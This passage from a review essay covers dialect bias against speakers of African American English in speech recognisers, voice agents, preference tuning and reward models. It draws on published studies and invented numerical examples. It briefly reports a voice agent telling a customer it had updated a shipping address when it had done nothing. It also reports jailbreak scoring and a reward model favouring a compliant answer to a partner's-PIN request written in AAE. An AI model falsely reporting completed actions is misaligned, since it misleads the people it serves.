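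The Irish results offer some evidence that improvements carry over from one kind of speech to another. The extra 30 hours came mostly from broadcast conversations and the test used new speakers reading aloud, yet errors fell for all three dialects. Google's classifier, trained on interviews and videos, also found voice searches that improved the recogniser. The gain was smaller in the metropolitan areas than in the South, and both tests used searches the classifier had chosen.

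There is less evidence that the changed objectives help beyond the tuning data. Swain and colleagues tuned and tested on a single corpus, and Bartelds and colleagues tested each language on the same source they used for training. The fine-tuned Whisper in the tutoring study was given only lessons from one organisation. The best evidence of improvement beyond the tuning data is therefore for extra recordings from the right speakers, but none of these studies tested whether a repair narrows the gap between AAE and Mainstream US English on an independent collection.

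## From misheard words to unserved intentions

Developers mostly judge a repair by whether it lowers the word error rate (WER). But people who talk to a device rarely want a transcript for its own sake. They want it to set a timer, make a phone call, or send a message that says what they meant. The argument about training data connects transcribing people's words to doing what they want through its fourth premise, that a speaker whom the software misrecognises does not get what they asked for.

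That premise is too strong. If somebody says "set a timer for ten minutes" and the recogniser writes "set the timer for ten minutes", the WER is 1/6, but the timer still goes off on time. If the recogniser writes "two" for "ten" instead, the WER is the same, but the timer goes off eight minutes early.

### Right words, wrong action

A system can also fail people when it receives their words correctly. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave people retail tasks, such as returning an item or changing an order. The participants typed their requests to a customer-service agent that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which ruled out speech-recognition errors. A task counted as complete only if the shop's database ended up exactly as the instructions required and the agent had given all the necessary information.

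The agent completed 50.6 percent of tasks for white speakers of Mainstream US English and 39.4 percent for Black speakers of AAE. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the task. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 percentage points, but that group included only 22 AAE speakers. Participants reported their own dialect, and people who speak AAE do not always type it, so AAE grammar may not be the cause.

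Agents that take spoken requests can fail in both ways. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI, released between December 2025 and February 2026, on similar tasks. When they replaced callers' American accents with a range of accents, success on retail tasks fell from 48 to 30 percent for xAI's agent and from 71 to 60 percent for OpenAI's, but only from 45 to 44 percent for Google's. The callers were synthetic voices, so these figures only roughly indicate what real speakers would experience.

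The researchers also examined 43 failed conversations on tasks that text models could do but most of the voice agents could not, even with clear sound. Faulty reasoning by the agent caused 13 of the failures and transcription errors caused 10. In one conversation, an agent told the customer it had updated a shipping address when it had done nothing. Transcription errors were most damaging at the start of a call. Agents often got a name or email address wrong even after the customer had spelled it out, so they could not look up the account.

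### Speakers who do the repair work

Some requests succeed only after the speaker changes how they talk. In *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) asked 30 African Americans to keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. Participants recorded short videos, answered questions soon after using a device, and recreated a bad experience on camera.

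Twenty-eight of the 30 participants (93 percent) said they had changed the way they spoke to get better results. When errors occurred, 23 felt frustrated, 15 angry and 10 anxious. Having to change their speech bothered 20 and made five self-conscious. Some errors also affected other people. One participant's phone called the wrong person without first checking the name. Another said that the technology had "conveyed the opposite message than what I had originally intended", and that somebody else lost a lot of time as a result.

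The 93 percent is not an estimate for African Americans in general. The researchers chose participants from 1,865 survey respondents and took only those who already believed that the way they spoke caused errors. They had no comparison group, and they acknowledge that phones may call the wrong person just as often for everyone else.

In a larger study, *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) analysed responses from 215 people whose dialects are underrepresented in speech technology: 86 in Atlanta, 61 on the Gulf Coast of Mississippi and Louisiana, 43 in Miami Beach and 25 in Tucson. Most of the Atlanta participants were Black, and most in Tucson were Native American. The Gulf Coast group included speakers of French Creole, and the Miami Beach group included many people of Caribbean heritage. Participants answered a questionnaire online or in an interview between July 2023 and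 August 2025. The table shows what they did when the technology failed to understand them. The Atlanta participants answered an earlier version of the questionnaire, which lacked some of the options.

| Response to a failure | Share of participants | Number asked |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the request | 82.8% | 215 |
| Spoke louder | 72.9% | 129 |
| Slowed down | 71.3% | 129 |
| Did the task by hand | 69.0% | 129 |
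| Enunciated more | 66.7% | 129 |
| Changed words or phrases | 59.7% | 129 |
| Stopped using the technology | 49.8% | 215 |
| Imitated the voice assistant | 26.5% | 215 |
| Asked another person to do it | 21.9% | 215 |

One Gulf Coast participant said of Siri, "I put on my white voice when I use it." Many participants knew that developers had not built these products with them in mind, yet still blamed themselves. A Navajo speaker in Tucson always wondered "what am I doing wrong", while also saying that the failures were not the user's fault. Someone in Atlanta reported feeling "inadequate speaking my own first language". Even so, three-quarters of participants were willing to provide voice recordings to improve the technology.

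Liang and Wassink take the 49.8 percent as people who gave up on speech recognition completely. But everyone in the study reported using voice technology regularly, so some may have meant that they gave up on one product or one attempt. The study also had no comparison group of Mainstream US English speakers, who presumably get misheard too. It is therefore better evidence of how people deal with being misheard than of how much more often some groups have to.

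### Why WER misses this effort

WER doesn't measure how many times a person had to repeat a request. Suppose someone who pronounces "ten" like "tin" asks for a ten-minute timer three times. The recogniser first writes "set a time for tin minutes", then "set a timer for tin minutes". On the third attempt the speaker puts on a different accent, and the recogniser gets every word right. The three attempts contain 18 words and three errors, so the WER is 0.17, the same as for the person whose request was transcribed with only one error, "the" for "a". If a company scored only the request that worked, the WER would be zero.

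The tests in earlier studies can't capture this effort either. In a CORAAL interview, the speaker is talking to another person and has no reason to adapt to a machine. In recordings from a product, the customers may already have adapted. To measure the effort, a company would have to record how many attempts and how much time each request took, and whether the speaker changed their words or pronunciation. Those records would still miss the effort of people who think about every sentence before saying it, or who type instead.

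### Patients and nurses at home

A patient talking to a nurse has less chance to correct a speech recogniser's errors, because it runs in the background and the patient may never see the transcript. In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) studied visits by nurses from VNS Health, a large home-care organisation in New York. They wanted to use recordings of these visits to predict which patients were at risk, partly because up to half of the risk factors that patients and nurses discuss never reach the medical record.

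The researchers recorded 16 Black and 19 white patients through wireless microphones clipped to their clothes. They tested the recognisers on the longest suitable recordings, which came from five Black and five white patients. Research assistants with healthcare backgrounds transcribed these word for word, including every "um" and repetition, because commercial transcription services had made too many mistakes, with a WER of 14 percent. The final test set had 475 utterances from the Black patients and 385 from the white patients.

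| System | Median WER, white patients | Median WER, Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, general | 33% | 50% |
| Amazon, medical | 37% | 54% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 72% | 75% |

The difference for Whisper could be due to chance. A fourth system, wav2vec 2.0, had a median word error rate of 91 percent, and the researchers left it out of the rest of the analysis.

Amazon's general system did much worse on short utterances, with an average WER of 86 percent on those of fewer than five words and 37 percent on those of more than 11. This was mainly because the software that identifies speakers attributed the patient's words to someone else, so a correctly transcribed "okay" could still count as missing. The general system also missed 13 of 21 medical names, such as "Tylenol" and "Xanax", and the medical system missed 10. Of 52 other names, such as "Pennsylvania", the general system missed 28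 and the medical system missed 33. Errors on names were more common for white patients than for Black patients, the reverse of the overall pattern.

Zolnoori and colleagues also counted words by category in the human and machine transcripts. For Black patients, the counts from both Amazon systems differed most from the human counts on words that express emotion. The general system also left out negations such as "not", mostly in Black patients' speech. If a patient says "I'm not taking it" and the system drops the "not", the nurse's record will mean the opposite of what the patient said.

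With five patients in each group, one or two unusual voices could have produced much of the gap, and the significance tests seem to have treated each utterance as independent. Several patients also had illnesses, including lung disease, that can affect speech. The gap on Amazon's systems agrees with larger studies, but its size is uncertain. The researchers did not follow what happened to the patients, so they infer the risks of misdiagnosis and wrong treatment from the errors.

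*Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) reviewed 32 studies published between 2008 and 2025. It concluded that speech recognition can save clinicians typing but is unsafe without human checking, and it found little research linking the accuracy of speech recognition to patients' safety or diagnoses. In one outpatient study, AI-based documentation cut the time to finish a note by about 26 percent. In other studies, clinicians spent much of the saved time making corrections.

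The review found that speech recognisers often miss short words that carry a lot of meaning. Google's and Amazon's systems got "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong more than 90 percent of the time, although either can be a patient's whole answer to a question. In mental health care, one system missed about a fifth of terms related to depression and did worse on statements about self-harm. Many of the systems studied are now old. The review's evidence on Black patients comes partly from Zolnoori and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their result.

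### When users leave

A company that trains on its customers' recordings may make its own errors worse. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled how this could happen. People who get too many errors stop using the product, so their group supplies less of the next training set. The retrained system then makes more errors for those who remain, and more of them leave. For each group g, the model is

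λ_g(next round) = λ_g(now) × ν(R_g) + b_g

Here λ_g is the number of users from the group, R_g is the group's average loss or error, and b_g is the number of newcomers. The function ν gives the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the error rises. Dividing λ_g by the total number of users gives the group's share of the next training set.

In an invented example, the fraction of users who leave each round equals the error rate R, so the fraction who stay is ν(R) = 1 − R. Group A has 800 users and an error rate of 10 percent. It loses 80 users and gains 80 each round, so it stays the same size, and it has enough data to keep its error rate constant. Group B starts with 200 users, an error rate of 25 percent and 20 newcomers a round. Its error rate doubles whenever its number of users falls to a quarter of what it was. In the first round, 150 of its 200 users stay and 20 join, which makes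 170.

| Round | Users in group B | B's share of all users | Error for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 170 | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| 2 | 144 | 15.2% | 29.5% |
| 5 | 87 | 9.8% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 44 | 5.2% | 53.2% |
| Long run | 32 | 3.8% | 62.5% |

At the end, group B still makes up a fifth of the newcomers but less than 4 percent of the users. Without retraining, its error rate would have stayed at 25 percent and the group would still have shrunk, but only to 80 users. Feedback from retraining accounts for the further fall to 32 users and the whole rise in the error rate. The effect would be smaller if the error rate depended less strongly on the data.

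Hashimoto and colleagues showed that accuracy can diverge between two groups even when they start with equal size and equal accuracy. In their simulation, the best rule for one group was right only half the time for the other. A small random difference in accuracy made slightly more people leave one group, and training then favoured the other. After about 300 rounds, accuracy for the smaller group was falling rapidly in most runs. When they trained with extra weight on the examples with the highest loss, without using group labels, accuracy for both groups stayed at about 80 percent.

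They also tested the model on text prediction, with 1,000 online workers. Each worker retyped ten tweets in either AAE or Mainstream US English, using one of ten autocomplete systems, then said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used those answers in the equations to simulate what would happen over time. Giving extra weight to high-loss examples raised the predicted retention for AAE from 0.70 to 0.85. But the researchers assigned the tweets, so workers who retyped AAE did not necessarily speak it, and workers might not have done what they said they would.

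Nobody seems to have observed the full loop in a speech product. Researchers would need a company's records of who stayed, what data it trained on and how the product's errors changed over several versions. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) is a mathematical analysis that assumes people leave as their losses rise. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey from November, found little evidence of any kind on how fairness changes over time.

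Some evidence supports separate parts of the loop. About half of Liang and Wassink's participants said they had stopped using the technology in some sense, and many of Google's Black customers change how they speak to its products. The equation leaves out this adaptation because it counts people and not how they talk. A company could keep every Black customer and still lose AAE from its data, and its user numbers would not show the loss.

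However, many people cannot stop using a system that mishears them. A patient does not choose the nurse's software, and a caller may have no other way to reach a bank. Developers also buy recordings and take audio from the web, so future training data depend less on who uses their systems now. Newer open models make far fewer errors on Black speakers' speech than older ones did, so if the feedback loop operates at all, other improvements have outweighed it in this case.

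### Recovering the meaning from a faulty transcript

A defender of current systems could accept all the measured error gaps but deny that they matter much, because a chat model can often work out what someone meant from a bad transcript. Almost any chat model would read "set a timer for tin minutes" as ten minutes. If this is right, the gap in how often people get what they wanted could be much smaller than the gap in word error rate (WER).

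Pulikodan, K and colleagues (2025), in *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models*, found that language models improve the worst transcripts most. GPT-4o-mini reduced the word error rate of Whisper's smallest version on European Parliament speeches from 44 to 22 percent, but it raised the largest version's rate on audiobooks from 4.4 to 5.2 percent. This favours the defender, since the speakers whose transcripts have the most errors would gain the most.

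The same researchers then tested understanding more directly. One language model wrote questions about each passage, a second answered them from the correct text and again from the recogniser's output, and a third judged whether the answers matched. For the parliamentary speeches, 47 percent of answers differed with the smallest Whisper and 43 percent with the largest, although the largest had less than half the WER. Pulikodan and colleagues suggest that recognisers of all sizes get rare words wrong and that language models often fail to restore them. The percentages may be too high, because a model can answer the same question differently even when the text is unchanged. The test also used older models and did not separate speakers by dialect.

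Newer models do not always do better. Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, gave Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the five most likely transcripts of each utterance from noisy meetings and dinner parties. The model removed only 5 to 6 percent of the word errors. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) reports much larger improvements for West Frisian, a minority language of the Netherlands, but GPT-5.1 had particular trouble deciding when to insert a word. In AAE, an added word can change the meaning, as when "I be in my office" becomes "I'll be in my office".

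Language models that process speech directly, without a transcript, could in principle avoid such losses. Ginjala and colleagues found no sign that building a recogniser on a language model widens racial gaps. In one such system, Granite-Speech 8B, the worst-served ethnic group had 2.3 times the error rate of the best-served one, compared with at least 3.1 times for every version of Whisper they tested. But a model that receives the voice can also respond to the accent. *VIBE* (2026) tested 12 of these models on open-ended tasks and found that every model's answers varied significantly with the speaker's accent or gender, most of all on advice tasks. Different answers are not necessarily worse, but they can do harm where software scores people, as in automated job interviews.

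Recovery therefore depends on how much context there is. A long, rambling question contains many clues to its meaning, while "call Keisha", "uh-uh" and "I'm not taking it" contain almost none. In such cases it is safest to ask. Parashar and colleagues found that asking people to repeat the doubtful words removed between 16 and 23 percent of the errors in meetings, several times as many as correction by a language model alone, although they simulated the replies. They warn that people whose accents are scarce in the training data might face more of these interruptions, which would return the repair work to the speakers who already do most of it.

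## How preference tuning turns judgements into a target

Speech recognisers train on transcripts that count as correct, but a chat model has to answer questions such as "Should I take the job?", which have no single correct answer. Developers therefore ask people which of two or more answers is best, and train the model on their judgements. According to the fifth premise of the argument about training data, these judgements have the same kind of imbalance as speech collections, and the model inherits it.

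### From comparisons to a tuned model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the usual procedure. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers by paid contractors. The contractors then ranked four to nine machine-written answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

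The researchers used the pairs from about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry formula converts two such numbers into a predicted vote:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

The predicted probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each answer should win half the time. If answer 1's reward is higher by 1, answer 1 should win 73 percent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88 percent. The loss on each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the formula gave to the rater's choice. As with transcripts, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

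In the last step, the model answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning program adjusts the model to raise the average of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the probability that the model now gives to the answer, and π_ref the probability it gave before this step. The second term penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and a larger β keeps it closer. Without this term, training could push the model towards odd answers that the reward model overrates.

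The procedure worked well by the contractors' own standards. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does the same job without a separate reward model. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* that the objective above has an exact solution, which lets us write the reward in terms of the tuned model's own probabilities. Substituting that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a formula for training the model directly on the winning and losing answers. Whose judgements decide the winners matters as much here as it does with a separate reward model.

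### A minority among the raters

In an invented example, a prompt has two possible answers. Group A supplies 95 percent of the votes, and its raters prefer answer 1 with a probability of 0.7. Group B supplies 5 percent, and its raters prefer answer 1 with a probability of only 0.1. The reward model doesn't know who cast which vote, so it fits the pooled rate:

0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.67

The difference between the two rewards is then log(0.67/0.33), or about 0.71. Group A's votes alone would give 0.85, and group B's alone would give −2.2.

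In the exact solution, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). The table assumes the two answers were equally likely at the start. The last two columns give the chance that a member of each group prefers the answer the model gives.

| Tuning | Model gives answer 1 | Suits group A | Suits group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| β = 1 | 67% | 57% | 36% |
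| β = 0.5 | 80% | 62% | 26% |
| β = 0.1 | over 99.9% | 70% | 10% |

With β at 1, the model reproduces the split in the votes. Stronger tuning turns a two-thirds majority into near certainty, and the gap between the groups grows from about 20 points to 60.

Group B would need a third of the votes to flip the choice, because ⅔ × 0.7 + ⅓ × 0.1 = 0.5. The smaller group needed 62 percent of the data in the "col'" example, but group B needs less because its preference is stronger than the majority's. Near the tipping point, the mix of raters has a large effect. With β at 0.1, raising B's share from 30 to 40 percent cuts the frequency of answer 1 from 69 to 17 percent. On questions where the groups agree, the mix makes no difference to the target.

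The choice of raters, the method of combining their votes, and the dialects in the texts they rate can all skew preference data in favour of some people.

### Who the raters are

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Nineteen answered a voluntary survey, and most of them were under 35 and came from the United States or Southeast Asia. The company chose contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, using a rough cut-off of 75 percent. The researchers also wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged on simple questions partly because the instructions told raters to reward humility. A transcription firm's style guide can shape a speech recogniser in much the same way.

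Two contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73 percent of the time. Since most pairs had only one rater, it is hard to tell whether the disagreements were random or followed people's backgrounds. The researchers also trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the raters and used them to predict the choices of the rest. Accuracy was 69.6 percent, compared with 72.4 percent for raters whose choices were in the training data. This suggests the reward models had learned more than the tastes of a few individuals, but all the raters had passed the same screening, so the test doesn't show how well the models would predict other people's choices.

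Raters for an earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), were "more likely to be White and American". Even such brief descriptions are unusual. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) points out that little is publicly known about who rated the answers in most reward model datasets.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited a much broader pool, paying 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. The British and American samples roughly matched the census, but the pool as a whole was still disproportionately white, Western and educated. Everyone spoke English, and the questionnaire asked about their proficiency but not their dialect.

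The researchers used the ratings to test what happens when a small panel picks one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew panels of up to 100 people from the American sample, found the model each panel rated highest, and calculated how well it suited the whole sample and parts of it. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a poor model. All-male panels made worse choices for the population than mixed panels of the same size. All-white panels appeared to make better choices for the population on average, but non-white people were worse off.

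Participants compared up to four models at a time, and the most popular model was the first choice only 45 percent of the time. Even a more representative panel would have left most people with a model they did not like best. The experiment is only a rough guide to preference tuning because the panels chose among finished models rather than training a new one.

Human raters are no longer the only source of judgements. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, describe methods that use another AI system as the judge and others that check mathematics or code with a program. They find that human feedback remains the dominant method for alignment. A program that checks arithmetic doesn't rely on raters whose preferences could skew the result, but an AI judge may carry over the preferences of the people whose judgements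 trained it.

### Which dialects the raters see

Recruiting raters who speak AAE would not by itself put AAE into the data. About 96 percent of InstructGPT's data was classified as English by software that identifies languages but not dialects. Most of the prompts for the reward model came from OpenAI's customers, whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that started with its own employees, and the answers came from OpenAI's models. If both answers in a pair are in Mainstream US English, a rater who would like a reply in AAE cannot choose one.

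Raters also have to understand the prompt. OpenAI's contractors judged answers to other people's requests, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors may have misread what the user wanted. The researchers told them to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, which could remove some dialect from the data. A rater who understood AAE no better than the Philadelphia court reporters did might take "When you tryna go to the store?" as a question about a failed attempt to get there, and reward an answer to that. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. A shortage of AAE in the rated texts could help explain why most of the reward models that Mire and colleagues tested predicted people's choices less accurately for texts in AAE.

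The separation of raters from users also makes it harder for a minority to avoid being outvoted. A recogniser can pick up clues to a speaker's dialect from the recording, but a prompt may contain clues only to the user's dialect, not the rater's. The reward model therefore must fit the pooled rate even if it can recognise every dialect perfectly. PRISM avoids this problem because its participants rated answers to their own prompts, and each rating is linked to the rater's profile.

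### What a comparison leaves out

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Its main example is a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a federal programme for low-income students. If the company tunes the chatbot on users' votes, the chatbot will mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but could be a disaster for those who need the money.

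Suppose that reading about the grant is worth −1 to 80 percent of users and +20 to the other 20 percent. Its average value is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2

so the chatbot should mention it if the aim is to do the most good overall. But an answer that mentions the grant loses 80 percent of its comparisons, because a vote records which answer won and not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such votes alone, however many there are.

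They also show that when there are more than two answers and the data cover all pairs evenly, a single reward model ranks the answers by Borda count, which here means each answer's average win rate against the others. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z, and 40 percent rank them Y, Z, X. X wins 60 percent of its comparisons. Y wins 40 percent against X and 100 percent against Z, for an average of 70 percent, so Y gets the highest reward although most raters prefer X. A minority's favourite can therefore win if the majority also ranks it highly.

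The result is easy to change. If the developer leaves out Z, X wins. The majority could also make X win by falsely ranking Y last. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

As a remedy, they propose a reward model that returns a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range is a sign that hidden context affects the votes. They tested it on a public dataset in which raters had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text of the answers explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness half, 77 percent for the harmlessness half, and only 53 percent when the halves were mixed. The method had detected the conflict without data on which instructions each rater had followed.

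Siththaranjan and colleagues then used a cautious score from near the bottom of each range. They tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25 percent of these prompts, compared with 13 percent when using the cautious score. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent. But the conflict in this test was between instructions rather than groups of people. The method can show a developer that votes conflict, but someone still has to find out who disagrees and decide what to do.

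### Methods for divided preferences

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward must cost a minority with distinctive preferences something. They compare the model tuned on everybody's votes with the best model for one group, and measure the difference by that group's own reward. In simplified form, their result is

loss to the group ≥ C × ε(1 − η) / β²

where η is the group's share of the votes, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and C stands for the remaining terms. The minimum loss is larger for smaller and more distinctive groups, and for stronger tuning. The proof assumes a simple, linear form of reward model.

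They also used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different preferences, and trained reward models on the votes. The table shows how often the reward models predicted each group's choices correctly.

| Ratio of majority to minority raters | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

Even with a minority of one in three, the reward model did no better on the minority's choices than a coin flip, which would be right half the time. The majority gained only about 5 points from its larger share.

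Their alternative groups raters by how they vote. The program starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats the assignment and retraining. This requires no data on anyone's race or dialect, but it does require a record of which votes came from the same person. The tuning step then raises the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest.

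In one experiment, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to the original in 57.5 percent of comparisons by one group's standards and 60 percent by the other's. For a model tuned on a single reward, learned from ten majority votes for every minority vote, the figures were 55 percent by the majority's standards and 45 percent by the minority's. This is encouraging, but GPT-4 served as both the raters and the judge, the test had only 50 prompts, and real raters may not fall into two neat groups.

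It is also difficult to decide which group is worst off, because votes determine only the differences between rewards. A developer can add any constant to one group's rewards without changing the predicted votes. If the developer sets the reward of answer 2 to zero for both groups in the two-answer example, answer 1 has a reward of 0.85 for A and −2.2 for B, so maximising the lower reward favours answer 2. If the developer sets the reward of answer 1 to zero instead, the same rule favours answer 1. Ouyang and colleagues also had to fix a zero point, but with a single reward model this choice does not affect which answer has the higher reward.

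A simpler method adds the groups' rewards using fixed weights. *MPO* (2025) shows that Chakraborty and colleagues' method generalises this one, and notes that both have practical limitations.

Ramesh and colleagues avoid separate reward models by applying the worst-group objective, which others have tried for speech, to DPO and a related method. They also add each rater's group to the prompt so the model can learn different answers for different groups. They tested this with Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each country, they treated the most popular answer as the winner and a random other answer as the loser. The worst-group objective improved results for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries.

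Egypt and Japan appear to have had the worst results under ordinary tuning, judging by the order in which the paper lists them. Japan had the most data of the five countries, so the number of votes cannot be the whole explanation. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the poor results to the original model, which already did badly on both countries. The test also kept only the most popular answer in each country, which erased disagreement within it. Ramesh and colleagues' objective requires a group label for every vote, and they warn that it may lower average performance.

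Applied to the two-answer example with β at 0.1, these approaches give very different results:

| Method | Model gives answer 1 | Suits group A | Suits group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every vote equally | over 99.9% | 70% | 10% |
| Give each group equal weight | 2% | 31% | 89% |
| Minimise the worst group's loss | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Answer each group separately | A: over 99.9%, B: under 0.1% | 70% | 90% |

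Giving the two groups equal weight lets 5 percent of the raters overrule the other 95 percent. Minimising the worst group's loss treats both groups alike, but neither does better than before tuning. Giving each group its own answer serves both best, but the model then has to know which group a user belongs to. For dialect, that means asking or guessing from how the person writes. A guess could be wrong, and some people who write in AAE may want the same answer as everyone else.

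### Reinforcement learning on transcripts

Developers have begun to use the same kind of training for speech recognition. In *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Speech Recognition*, Shivakumar, Gu and colleagues (2025) tuned two Amazon recognisers built on language models. The recogniser produces several candidate transcripts of one recording (the "group" in the title), a formula scores each one, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely.

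The main score is the negative of the word error rate against a human reference transcript, and nobody compares the candidates or says which they prefer. Another version gives 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Shivakumar and colleagues call this human feedback because people wrote the references, but the recogniser had already trained on transcripts from the same datasets, so the new stage rewards agreement with the old target.

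Suppose the speaker says "he a pastor", the transcriber has written "he's a pastor", and the candidates are split evenly between the two. The training formula subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, so a candidate with the added verb scores +1 and an accurate one scores −1. These scores would be the same even if the two versions differed by ten words, and they would be reversed if the reference were verbatim. With the exact-match reward and the transcriber's version as the reference, "he a pastor" scores no higher than gibberish.

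The method does reduce errors. On recordings of European Parliament speeches in German, it cut the larger recogniser's WER from 10.9 to 8.9 percent. The improvement was much greater on meetings, which neither system had trained on. There, the smaller recogniser's WER on speech from headset microphones fell from 56 to 20 percent, mainly because it inserted fewer words that nobody had said. Whisper large-v3 often made the same kind of error on Indian accents, so speakers with those accents might benefit from similar training.

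Shivakumar and colleagues did not test this. They break their results down by language and dataset, but not by dialect or accent. No other work that tunes recognisers this way seems to report results for AAE. Shivakumar and colleagues suggest that future rewards could measure meaning instead of matching words. Developers could also play recordings back to the speakers and ask which transcript matches what they meant.

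## What reward models and tuned models do with dialect

If raters judged little text in AAE, a reward model trained on their judgements could go wrong in several ways that are easy to confuse. It could be worse at telling which of two AAE answers is better. It could score an answer in AAE lower than the same answer in Mainstream US English. It could also score answers in Mainstream US English higher when the user has written in AAE, which would steer the tuned model towards replying in that variety.

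Inaccurate scores from a reward model would make a chatbot less helpful or less safe for people who write in African American English (AAE). Lower scores for AAE would teach the chatbot not to write it. Steering the chatbot away from AAE harms users only if they would prefer replies in their own dialect.

### Judging answers in AAE

Mire and colleagues looked for all three problems in 17 open reward models. They started from RewardBench, a public test in which every prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. People chose the better answer for some prompts. For others, the test's creators assumed that a strong model's answer was better than a weak model's. Mire and colleagues removed prompts involving code, which left 1,843, and used two programs to translate each prompt and both its answers into AAE. One program applies ten rules of grammar, such as leaving out "is". The other respells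 words to show pronunciation, such as "wiff" for "with".

A reward model is right about a prompt if it scores the better answer higher, so guessing would be right half the time. Average accuracy was about 78 percent on the original texts and 74 percent on the translations. All 17 models did worse on the translations, by up to 7 percentage points, and for 12 of them the drop was too large to attribute to chance.

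One reward model scored a refusal above the answer "1234" when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but mistakenly scored "1234" above the refusal when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" A chatbot tuned on such scores would learn to refuse the request in one dialect and comply with it in the other.

The translations themselves may have caused some of the drop. For the prompt "Divide 45 by 9", the programs turned the correct answer into "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", and a reward model scored it below the wrong answer, "22.5". Another translated answer begins "Of course! I'd am happy to help you", which is not AAE grammar. In four of the eight failures that Mire and colleagues print, only the answers differ between the two versions, so the reward model could not have misunderstood the user's dialect.

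AAE speakers had checked both programs. Three judged each grammar rule correct at least 91 percent of the time. Linguistics students who speak AAE gave the respelled texts 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural. Mire and colleagues did not test Mainstream US English with equally odd spelling, so it is unclear how much of the 4-point drop comes from dialect rather than the spelling.

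They suggest that a shortage of AAE in the training data is part of the cause. They ran a dialect classifier on samples of the public preference data behind 13 of the models. The average AAE score was between 0.05 and 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for texts by people writing in AAE. Because the scores were low for every model, the data cannot show whether a reward model trained on more AAE would have done better.

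### Scoring the same content in two dialects

Mire and colleagues then compared the scores for two versions of the same text. They also used 2,365 pairs written by people, most of them AAE tweets paired with rewrites in Mainstream US English. Each effect size in the table is the average difference between the two scores divided by a standard deviation. A positive number means the mainstream version scored higher.

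| Comparison | Range of effect sizes | Models scoring Mainstream US English higher | Models scoring AAE higher | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated texts | 0.44 to 1.03 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-written texts | −0.65 to 0.34 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Machine-translated replies to mainstream prompts | 0.39 to 0.96 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
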